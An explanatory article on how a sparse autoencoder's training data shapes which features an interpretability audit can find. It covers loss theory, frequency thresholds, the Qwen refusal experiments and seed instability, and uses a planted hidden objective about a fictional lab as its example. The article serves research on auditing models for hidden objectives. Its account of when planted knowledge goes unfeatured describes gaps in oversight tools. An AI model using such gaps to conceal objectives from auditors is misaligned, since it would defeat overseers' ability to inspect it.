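# How a sparse autoencoder's training data affects the features found in a model audit

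## What a sparse autoencoder learns from, and where training data enters an audit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely have a meaning a person could name. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and many of these directions match something recognisable, such as a famous building or a kind of programming error.

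SAEs can be used in a model audit, which investigates whether a model has an objective or knowledge that its answers do not reveal. The auditor gives the model some text, looks up which SAE directions are active, and checks their labels for anything suspicious. But the text the SAE learned those directions from may limit what the auditor can find. This worry arose from an exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a model using invented documents. Auditors traced the objective partly through an SAE feature that was most active on text like those documents. If an SAE finds planted knowledge only after learning from the planted documents, such a success would be hard to repeat in a real audit, where nobody knows which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

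### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector called an activation, which encodes what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. The word "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

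SAE researchers assume that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. They also assume superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and a single number in the vector responds to several unrelated things. The overlap is tractable because any one token involves only a few of the model's concepts.

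The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has two parts. An encoder takes the activation $x$ and computes one number for each of its $F$ units:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so a unit whose pattern is absent stays at exactly zero. These units are the latents. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

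$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Here $W^{dec}_i$ is the direction for latent $i$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. An activation from a travel guide might be reconstructed as nine parts of a Golden Gate Bridge direction and four parts of a tourist-attraction direction, plus small amounts of other directions. The residual, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the sum does not reconstruct.

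Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|_2 \right]$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum after $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent. It includes the length of each latent's direction because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $W^{dec}_i$ to compensate. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Other designs control sparsity more directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the TopK version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents on each input, and Shi and colleagues describe JumpReLU, which gives each latent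 its own learned threshold.

Text enters through $\mathbb{E}_x$, an average over activations that researchers collect by running a chosen body of text, the dictionary data, through the model. Researchers don't supply a list of concepts. Peng and colleagues consider this the method's main strength, because it can find concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand. The drawback is that if a concept never affects an activation on the dictionary data, it changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty, so training doesn't favor learning a latent for it.

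A latent may still respond to a concept that is missing from the dictionary data. The encoder computes a value for any activation, including one from text unlike anything in that data, and a direction learned for one concept may also represent a related one. How often that happens, and how precisely, has to be tested.

### How a latent gets its meaning

A newly trained latent has an index and a direction but no name. To name it, researchers run text, called the labelling data, through the model and the encoder, record how active the latent is on each token, and pull out the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then reads these passages and describes what they have in common.

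Studies differ in which examples they use to interpret a latent. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the 20 inputs that activated a latent most. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses web text. It adds sequences sampled in proportion to their activation to the most strongly activating ones, marks the active tokens, and asks a language model to explain the latent. It scores the explanation by having a second language model use it to predict which of 14 shuffled sequences, ten of them random, activate the latent. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) mixes randomly sampled contexts with the five that activate the latent most strongly, because the strongest are often near-copies of each other and pull the label towards a shared surface pattern. It also supplies the words that the latent's direction makes the model more or less likely to produce, which is evidence that needs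 no labelling text.

Researchers use the word "feature" in several senses. Templeton and colleagues call every unit a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses the word for the concept inside the model and calls the learned direction a latent. In an audit, the useful definition of a feature is a latent to which somebody has assigned a meaning. By that definition, a dictionary can contain a latent for a concept but no feature for it, if nobody has assigned that latent a meaning.

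The meaning assigned to a feature depends on the labelling data, a problem that predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons of BERT, an early Google language model. When they searched questions from Quora, one neuron seemed to respond to song titles. When they searched Wikipedia passages, the same neuron appeared to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. They advised researchers to check every interpretation on more than one corpus. A score like *SAEBench*'s does not replace this check, because its test sequences come from the same kind of text as the label.

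### Four bodies of text

"Training data" can therefore mean several things in an audit. Suppose a developer invents a water-testing company, Halvern Labs, which secretly halves every lead reading it reports.

The developer generates thousands of news items and forum posts that state this and trains the model on them, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. Anthropic replicated Marks and colleagues' exercise on an open-weight model, using non-chat documents at this stage to simulate additional pretraining. Halvern is now in the model's own training data, but the model may not have learned the fact. The developer can check by asking it.

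Next, a researcher trains a dictionary on this model. The usual dictionary data is general web text, which contains nothing about Halvern unless the researcher adds the synthetic documents. For ordinary facts, the model's training data and the dictionary's are hard to tell apart. Templeton and colleagues used dictionary data very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training mixture, and they noted that they could not tell how much feature learning depended on a concept's frequency in one or the other. An invented fact removes this difficulty because the researcher decides where it appears.

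The labelling data may be the same as the dictionary data, as it was for Templeton and colleagues, or it may be a separate collection. *SAE Interprets MoE*, for example, uses 1.5 billion tokens that do not overlap with its SAEs' training text. A researcher can also search new text years later without changing the dictionary. So Halvern may be in the labelling data but not the dictionary data, or the other way round.

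Finally, the auditor's prompts affect which latents activate. If the auditor asks about cooking and the model's processing of the question doesn't involve Halvern, even a perfect latent for Halvern won't activate.

| Model's training data | Dictionary data | Labelling data | Prompts | What the auditor can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvern present | present | present | relevant | A dedicated latent can form, receive a fitting label and become active |
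| present | absent | present | relevant | The disputed case |
| present | present | absent | relevant | A latent can form, but its label comes from other passages |
| present | present | present | irrelevant | A well-labelled feature exists and stays silent |
| absent | present | present | relevant | A latent can form for text about Halvern, although the model never learned the fact |

The bottom row matters because a model that processes a document about Halvern represents the document's content whether or not it had learned any of it before. A latent that is active on the planted documents is therefore weak evidence that the model learned their content. For stronger evidence, an experimenter would need to find the latent active on text that doesn't state the fact, or make a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

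### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the model did learn about Halvern and the prompts are relevant, but the auditor finds no mention of the company or its readings in the labels of the active latents. At least three things may have gone wrong in the dictionary or its labels.

The dictionary may have no single latent for a concept that the model represents. This is the simplest kind of coverage gap, and the information can still be present across several latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a chat model, distinguishes between a dictionary that misses a concept and one in which the concept is "shattered across many latents". Part of the information may also be in the residual, which an auditor who reads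 only labels does not examine.

The dictionary may instead have a latent that is too coarse. It might respond to falsified measurements of every sort, including the Halvern case, doctored drug trials and rigged emissions tests. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls two concepts merged when the set of units active on every example of one leads to the same description as the set for the other. Shi and colleagues review related faults. In hedging, a dictionary with too few latents fuses concepts that tend to occur together. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some of its proper cases because a more specific latent activates on them instead, so the general latent is patchy as well as broad. A coarse latent still leaves a coverage gap, but it gives the auditor something to pursue. If a latent labelled "fraudulent test results"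 is active while the model writes an innocent water report, the auditor should investigate why.

In the remaining case, the latent is fine but its label is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that picks out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports another, for the idiom of having something under one's belt, that was described as "belt". For Halvern, the passages in ordinary web text that activate the latent most strongly might concern old pipes. The label would then be "lead in drinking water", and an auditor would pass over the latent in a report about water.

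An experimenter who knows the planted fact can separate these cases, for example by writing passages that involve Halvern's false readings and matched passages about an honest laboratory, then comparing every latent on the two sets. If no latent activates differently, the dictionary lacks a latent for the planted fact. If a latent responds to Halvern but just as strongly to other frauds, it is coarse. Puri and colleagues measure this with purity, which falls when text without the concept also produces high activations. If a latent responds to Halvern alone, the fault lies in its label. Correcting a label requires only another search through text, while a missing latent may require a new dictionary. A real auditor cannot run this comparison, because writing the passages requires the knowledge that the audit is meant to uncover.

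### The claim in three strengths

The suspicion that features for planted knowledge depend on the dictionary data can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The strict claim is that planted knowledge never gets a feature unless the dictionary's training data contained it. A latent that responds selectively to Halvern's falsified readings would refute this claim if the dictionary's training data demonstrably contained nothing about them. Showing this would require searching that data, including any text the model wrote, since a model that knows about Halvern may mention it unprompted. A coarse latent for fraud would not count, because a dictionary could learn one from ordinary news.

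The weaker claim, about frequency, is that planted knowledge gets a feature less often when the dictionary's training data lacks it. A single latent can't refute this. Testing it requires many planted facts and pairs of dictionaries whose training data differs only in whether it includes the documents, with other text replacing them to keep the volume equal. Each side also needs several training runs, because chance affects which latents form. The claim would fail if the share of facts with a dedicated latent differed between the two sides by too little to matter to an auditor. The dictionaries trained on the documents are a necessary comparison because a model may represent Halvern entirely through combinations of older concepts. In that case, no dictionary data would produce a dedicated latent, and its absence would not be evidence about the effect of the training data.

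The recognition claim is that a latent for the planted knowledge still forms when the dictionary is trained without the planted documents, but people find it harder to recognise. This could hold even if the frequency claim were false. An experimenter could refute the recognition claim by giving auditors suitable latents from both kinds of dictionary, without telling them which was which, and showing that they identified the planted fact equally often. Both dictionaries have to be labelled using the same data. Researchers often label a dictionary from its own training text, in which case removing the planted documents also removes them from the labelling data, and a poor label can be mistaken for a poor latent.

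## Theory: why rare concepts get no feature

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use them where they lower the average loss most. A concept that rarely appears in the SAE's training data has little effect on that average, so it may get no latent even if the model represents it strongly.

### What a latent saves

Suppose the model represents a concept as a direction of length one, at right angles to every other direction in the dictionary. The concept is present on a share $p$ of the tokens in the dictionary data, always with strength $m$. If no latent covers it, the reconstruction misses this part of the activation, and the squared error on each of those tokens is $m^2$. If a latent points in the concept's direction and has activation $a$, the loss becomes

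$$(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2(m-a)+\lambda$, which is zero at $a = m - \lambda/2$. The best activation is a little below the concept's true strength, because closing the last of the gap would add more penalty than it removed in error. At that value the loss is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting it from $m^2$ leaves $(m-\lambda/2)^2$, and since the latent costs nothing on tokens without the concept, the average saving per token is

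$$p\left(m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

This holds when $m$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. For a weaker concept the best activation is zero and a latent saves nothing.

With $\lambda = 2$, a latent for a common concept that appears on 1 token in 10,000 with strength 4 reduces the average loss per token by $0.0001 \times 3^2 = 0.0009$. A latent for a rare concept that appears on 1 token in 10 million with strength 10 reduces it by $0.0000001 \times 9^2 = 0.0000081$. The rare concept's latent reduces the loss nine times as much on each occurrence, but the concept would have to be about 111 times as frequent to match the common one. In a billion tokens of dictionary data, that means about 11,000 occurrences instead of 100. At its original frequency, the rare concept could match the common one only if its strength rose from 10 to about 96.

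These numbers are illustrative, since real values depend on how researchers scale the activations and choose $\lambda$, and a concept's strength varies from token to token. The formula gives the rare concept a positive value, so a dictionary with spare latents would gain from including it. The concept gets no latent when more valuable concepts use up the available ones. Frequency matters in the same way for a TopK dictionary, which has no sparsity penalty. There the saving is $pm^2$ minus the error that returns when the new latent displaces one of the $K$ that would otherwise be active.

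Rare concepts are also slower to learn. Training adjusts a latent's direction in small steps, each computed from a batch of tokens. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average step is proportional to how often the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, a concept 1,000 times rarer than another of equal strength would take about 1,000 times as long to learn to the same accuracy. Most SAE researchers use the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates by rescaling the steps. If frequencies follow a power law, and under some simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that the slowdown with Adam is at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or about 32 times in this example. Training could therefore end before a worthwhile latent forms.

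### Concepts that overlap or occur together

The assumption that all directions are at right angles does not hold under superposition. Suppose the dictionary already has a latent for scientific fraud, and the direction for Halvern's falsified readings has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). If nothing else on the token uses the fraud latent, it alone can reduce the loss by $(0.8m - \lambda/2)^2$. With $m = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, this is 49 of the 81 that a dedicated latent would achieve. Adding the dedicated latent reduces the loss by only the remaining 32, so the rare concept would now need to be about 280 times more frequent to match the common one.

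Concepts that always occur together can share a latent. Suppose the name Halvern and the idea of a halved reading always appear together, and their directions are at right angles with strengths 3 and 4. Two separate latents leave a loss of $5 + 7 = 12$ on each token. A single latent in the combined direction represents a strength of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. This leaves a loss of 9 and uses one fewer latent. Synthetic documents that repeat the same statement in many forms could produce such a merged latent.

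A third situation is a specific concept that appears only when a broader one does. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that every dictionary must satisfy if no small change to it would lower the loss. For a pair of latents $i$ and $j$ that are sometimes both inactive, the condition amounts to

$$\max_{x:\, f_i(x)=0} \frac{f_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}_x[f_j(x)]} \;\geq\; 1-\cos\theta_{ij}$$

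where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their directions. On at least one token where latent $i$ is inactive, latent $j$ has to be active enough relative to its own average. Rare, independent latents pass easily, because their average over all tokens is close to zero and almost any activation is many times larger. A Halvern latent that is active only when a general fraud latent is active fails, because the left side is then zero. Unless the two directions are identical, training can lower the loss by changing the pair. One possible change replaces the fraud latent with separate latents for each kind of fraud. The other is absorption, in which the fraud latent stops responding to Halvern.

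Dorrell uses the example of a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors. Since labradors never appear without dogs, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent. Similarly, if no latent is available for Halvern, the coarse fraud latent includes some of the Halvern direction, and an auditor might still pursue that latent. But if Halvern accounts for one in a thousand of the fraud latent's activations, it shifts that latent's direction by only about a thousandth, far too little to show in the label.

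### No occurrences and few occurrences

If a concept never occurs in the dictionary data, $p$ and the saving are both zero, however strongly the model represents the concept on other text. Adding latents or training longer on the same data would not change this. If the concept occurs even once, the saving is positive.

Dorrell proves a more general version. Once training has settled, adding a latent can lower the loss only if the residual on some token is longer than a threshold, $\lambda/2$ in the notation used here. With $\lambda = 2$, the threshold is 1, and a single Halvern token's residual of length 10 is well over it. So with a wide enough dictionary, adding a latent for a concept that occurred only once would lower the loss, but widening the dictionary would not help with a concept that never occurred.

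In practice, a single mention of Halvern would almost certainly have the same result as none. Dorrell's result is for an idealised dictionary that can choose the best activations for each token without a learned encoder. With unlimited latents, that dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent for every data point, though a latent that fits one token in one sentence hardly represents a concept. A real dictionary has millions of latents but is trained on far more tokens, so it cannot give each token its own latent.

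A latent learned for another purpose can respond to planted knowledge that was absent from the dictionary's training data, so a saving of zero does not prove the strict claim that such knowledge never gets a feature. In the fraud example, a Halvern token with no matching latent would have an error of 100. The fraud latent reduces the loss to 51 even if Halvern never appeared in its training data, and latents for water quality and commercial laboratories might reduce it further. The dictionary could then rebuild much of the concept without any one latent that identifies it.

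Some evidence from image models suggests that combinations of latents carry concepts in this way. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with attributes that people had marked in pictures. Small groups of latents consistently matched an attribute better than the best single latent did. A striped belly, for instance, might activate one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matched latents changed accordingly. Wider dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this test, so adding latents may not give each concept a more reliable latent. This trade-off may not hold for language models.

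### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept had to be to get a feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), preferring names with one common meaning. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model write an explanation of each latent. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The team estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared in a proxy for the autoencoder's training data.

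Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. The frequency at which a concept got a feature was similar across the four categories and lower in larger dictionaries. It depended on the number of live latents rather than the total, because many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

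| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents, approximately | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, the rare concept in the worked example, at 1 token in 10 million, would have slightly better than even odds of getting a feature in the largest dictionary and poor odds in the other two. A concept that appeared once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues suggested that the pattern might come from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is roughly $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If the concepts had similar strengths and the latents went to the most frequent ones, the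 cut-off frequency would be roughly inversely proportional to the number of latents.

Even the largest dictionary had clear gaps, which shows that a concept the model can recall does not always get a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

For planted knowledge, the rule is a rough guide at best. The test relied on written explanations, so a well-formed latent with a poor label would have counted as missing. The definition of a dead latent can also misclassify working latents for rare concepts as dead. If occurrences were spread at random, a working latent for a concept found on 1 token in 10 million would have about a 37% chance of never activating in the sample.

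The larger difficulty is that the dictionary data closely resembled Claude's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The model may therefore have represented rare concepts weakly, which would lower $m$ as well as $p$ in the formula. A planted concept could be represented more strongly than a natural concept of the same frequency in the dictionary data. It might then need fewer occurrences than the 2024 results suggest, although its strength makes no difference if it never occurs in that data.

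### Tests on synthetic data

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by generating artificial activations from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of its active directions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader feature is. The most common feature has a base frequency of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. Average strengths range only from 4 to 5, so frequency accounts for most of the difference in how much a latent for each feature would reduce the loss.

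They recommend training dictionaries with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries used on language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this size for 35 dictionaries of five designs, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 features and leave out the other 12,288. Even the rarest of the omitted features occurs around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. If the assumption is right, the dictionaries have too few latents to include these features, and more data of the same kind would not help.

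Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage of latents by giving each dictionary 16,384, one for every feature. Their method, BeFOND, detected the rarest quarter of the features more accurately than the standard SAE designs they tested, counting both misses and false alarms. BeFOND adjusts its learning steps for rarity and replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents suppress one another. Because it differs from the standard designs in both ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the correction for rarity. It does show that methods can differ in how well they detect rare features even when there is a latent for each one.

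The concepts these benchmarks call rare are much more common than the rare concepts in an audit. A frequency of 5 in 10,000 is 5,000 times that of the rare concept in the worked example, and five times that of the common one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test, reasoning that a method that fails on tidy artificial data is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing it is little evidence that a method will find a feature for a company mentioned a hundred times in a billion tokens of dictionary data.

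Their results also suggest that reconstruction error is an unreliable way to check for gaps. One design, Matching Pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. It reconstructed the activations well but recovered the true features poorly, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. A low residual on text about Halvern would therefore not show that the dictionary had a latent for Halvern.

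*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats missing training data as a separate source of failure. It lists three others: the concept does not fit the assumed form of a single direction, the limited number of active latents is poorly allocated, or the encoder computes the wrong activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues recommend testing the suspected cause while holding the others fixed. This matters for Halvern because better encoding cannot supply a latent that training never produced, and more documents may not help if the encoder fails to activate a latent that already exists. The survey includes specialised sampling of the training text among the methods that improve access to rare concepts.

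In an experiment described in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a training method called Group Bias Adaptation recovered all 128 artificial features when its settings covered the full range of feature frequencies, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. This shows that a wrong assumption about how rare features are can ruin recovery. The experiment did not compare data with and without a concept, so it does not directly measure the effect of missing data.

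### When the text differs from the training data

Dorrell's conditions can also be used to test whether a trained dictionary suits a given body of text. Dorrell tested a dictionary with 24,576 latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The dictionary data was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On fresh samples of that text, Dorrell checked 14 million pairs among the more active latents and found no violations. There were also none on English Wikipedia, but there were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

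Applying the dictionary to other layers of the same model had a similar effect. Layer 4 had 146 violations, layer 6 had 22, and layers 7 and 9 had none. Layer 10 had only three, even though the dictionary could no longer reconstruct the activations there, so the violation count does not fully measure how badly a dictionary fits.

The violations show how existing latents respond to unfamiliar input. In OpenWebText, one latent was active on islands and beaches, and another on stray spaces in prose. In Python code, the stray-space latent was active on indentation, and the island latent was active only there. An auditor relying on labels from web text would see "islands and beaches" on a block of code. The residuals on code also violated the corresponding condition, slightly for this dictionary and clearly for a smaller one with 768 latents. This suggests that the dictionaries lacked useful structure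 they could have learned from code.

All these differences involve a whole language or type of text, and a planted fact is much narrower. The main test used about 65,000 tokens from each collection and included only latents active on more than 0.5% of them (about 325 tokens). Invented news items and forum posts about Halvern are ordinary English prose, closer to Wikipedia than to Python. A dictionary could pass the test on those documents and still have no latent for Halvern.

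## Experiments that change only the dictionary's training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of a dictionary's training data by training two dictionaries on the same model with identical settings but different text. In 2024, a team did this for refusal, which is when a chat model declines a harmful request. The distinction drawn earlier between missing and shattered concepts also comes from their interim report.

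### Web text and chat text

The team collected activations at layer 13 of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a 24-layer model with about half a billion parameters. They trained two ReLU dictionaries with the same settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection that they used as general web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with many different chat models. They put the Pile passages into Qwen's chat format, as if a user had sent them, so that both training sets included the tokens that mark where a message begins and ends.

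They scored each dictionary on both kinds of text:

| Dictionary data | Test text | Active latents per token | Prediction recovered | Added prediction loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. For the two prediction columns, the team put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. A recovery of 100% would mean that the model predicted as well as it did with the original activations, and 0% would mean that it predicted no better than it did with the activations replaced by zeros.

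Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but the gaps were modest. On chat, the web-text dictionary explained about six percentage points less of the variance. An auditor who saw only these scores might reasonably have used the web-text dictionary on a chat model.

The difference was much larger for refusal. The team took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the model's activations at the last token of each instruction within each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction, $r$. Because $r$ comes from the model's activations alone, it is a known target that the model represents whether or not either dictionary has a latent for it.

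To see how well a dictionary captured $r$, the team reconstructed the same activations with the dictionary and took the difference again. The constant term $b^{dec}$ cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) W^{dec}_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is a latent's average activation on each group. The chat dictionary's $\hat{r}$ was closer to the true direction in both angle and length. The formula also ranks the latents, since those with the largest difference between the groups contribute most. The team kept only the top $k$ latents, chose new weights for them to fit $r$ as closely as possible, and repeated this for different values of $k$. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to beat a single latent from the chat dictionary.

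They then read the passages that most activated the top three latents in each dictionary. In the chat dictionary, two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third at the end of harmless ones. The web-text dictionary also had a latent for the end of harmless instructions. Its other two were harder to connect with refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The passages for both dictionaries came from the same chat data, so a difference in labelling data can't explain the contrast. But the team described their reading as shallow, and they knew which dictionary each latent came from, so this was not a test of the recognition claim.

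The web-text dictionary did have a latent somewhat related to refusal, which was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The team thought it represented references to harm in general. This is the coarse kind of coverage gap. The team attributed it to frequency, since harmful content is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. In a steering test, which tries to change a model's behaviour through a single latent, the chat dictionary's best refusal latent also had more effect than the web-text dictionary's.

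Another result suggests that dictionary data may not have to contain what an auditor is looking for. The team trained another dictionary on only the users' instructions from the chat data, about 100 million tokens with no replies. It still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text. Even without the replies, the model's activations at the end of a harmful request already reflected the coming refusal. By analogy, a dictionary might learn something about Halvern's false readings from ordinary questions about water testing, if those questions led the model to recall the false readings. The strict claim would then be false even if no document in the dictionary data stated the fact.

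### Crossing the text with the model

The activations a dictionary is trained on depend on the model as well as the text. To compare the two effects, the team trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, which has not had chat training, using the same tokens and settings as before. The team now had dictionaries for all four combinations of base or chat model with web or chat text, and tested how well each one reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction.

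The dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction more accurately than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and its best single latent was closer to the direction. For this task, using chat text mattered more than using the chat model.

The experiment covered one small model and one dictionary architecture, with a single training run for each condition. The team did not vary the sparsity penalty or the number of latents, and they said that a much wider dictionary might recover what the dictionary trained on web text missed. They replaced all of the dictionary's training text, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from harmful requests and how much from other properties of conversation.

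### How much the random seed changes

Running each condition only once is a serious weakness, because two dictionaries trained on identical text can still differ. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the learned features depend on the seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Researchers trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, but with different random seeds. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers matched them one to one across each pair to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were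 shared. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, 42% were shared. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activations well. Its nearest available partner in the other dictionary was an unrelated latent for short strings of characters inside longer words. An auditor who had only the other dictionary would not have been justified in concluding that the model had no feature for these citations, or that the dictionary's training data lacked them.

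Suppose a latent for Halvern forms in half of all training runs, whether or not the dictionary's training data includes the planted documents. An experimenter who trains one dictionary with the documents and one without has a 25% chance of finding the latent only in the first, and would then wrongly conclude that the documents caused it. If the experimenter trains five dictionaries with the documents and five without, the chance of finding the latent in all of the first five and none of the others is about one in a thousand.

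Two dictionaries can divide the same group of concepts differently and still cover all of them, so the 30% figure is not the chance that a particular concept gets a latent. The figure is also probably too low for the refusal experiment, because Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries, the type used there, agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, and that smaller dictionaries agreed more than larger ones. Both dictionaries trained on chat text, one from each version of Qwen, also beat the web-text dictionary from the chat model, which partly replicates the result. The comparison of one latent with 32 is less reliable, because another seed might have split refusal between two latents in the chat dictionary, which could have made the gap much smaller.

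### Later work on stability

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents in separately trained TopK dictionaries. This result may not conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, because the measures differ and an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also found that consistency depended on how frequent a feature was.

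They also prove a result about when two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. It requires perfect reconstruction of a set of examples that covers the possible combinations of latents thoroughly. For a toy dictionary with $d = 16$ latents, of which $k = 3$ are active at a time, the set has

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2 = 3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$$

examples. In practice much less can be enough, since their toy dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 samples. But for a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents the number is far larger than any collection of text, and the theorem gives no assurance about a concept that the data doesn't contain.

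Two sparse autoencoders with matching directions may still give an auditor different answers, because auditors read the active latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two sparse autoencoders can have exactly the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents on the same input. They also give conditions under which both the directions and the activations are nearly the same from run to run. Two modified designs based on their analysis were more stable than the standard TopK design.

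One of their conditions is that no two concepts always occur together. Planted documents that always pair Halvern with a halved reading would violate it, and different runs might then separate the two concepts differently. Documents that mention Halvern's address or staff without the readings would help.

Rare features seem to be the least stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries across many seeds, models and designs. The features that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The others each contributed little, and most responded to infrequent surface patterns in the text. Yet as a group they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in each run, which suggests that the dictionaries captured the same structure but divided it into different features.

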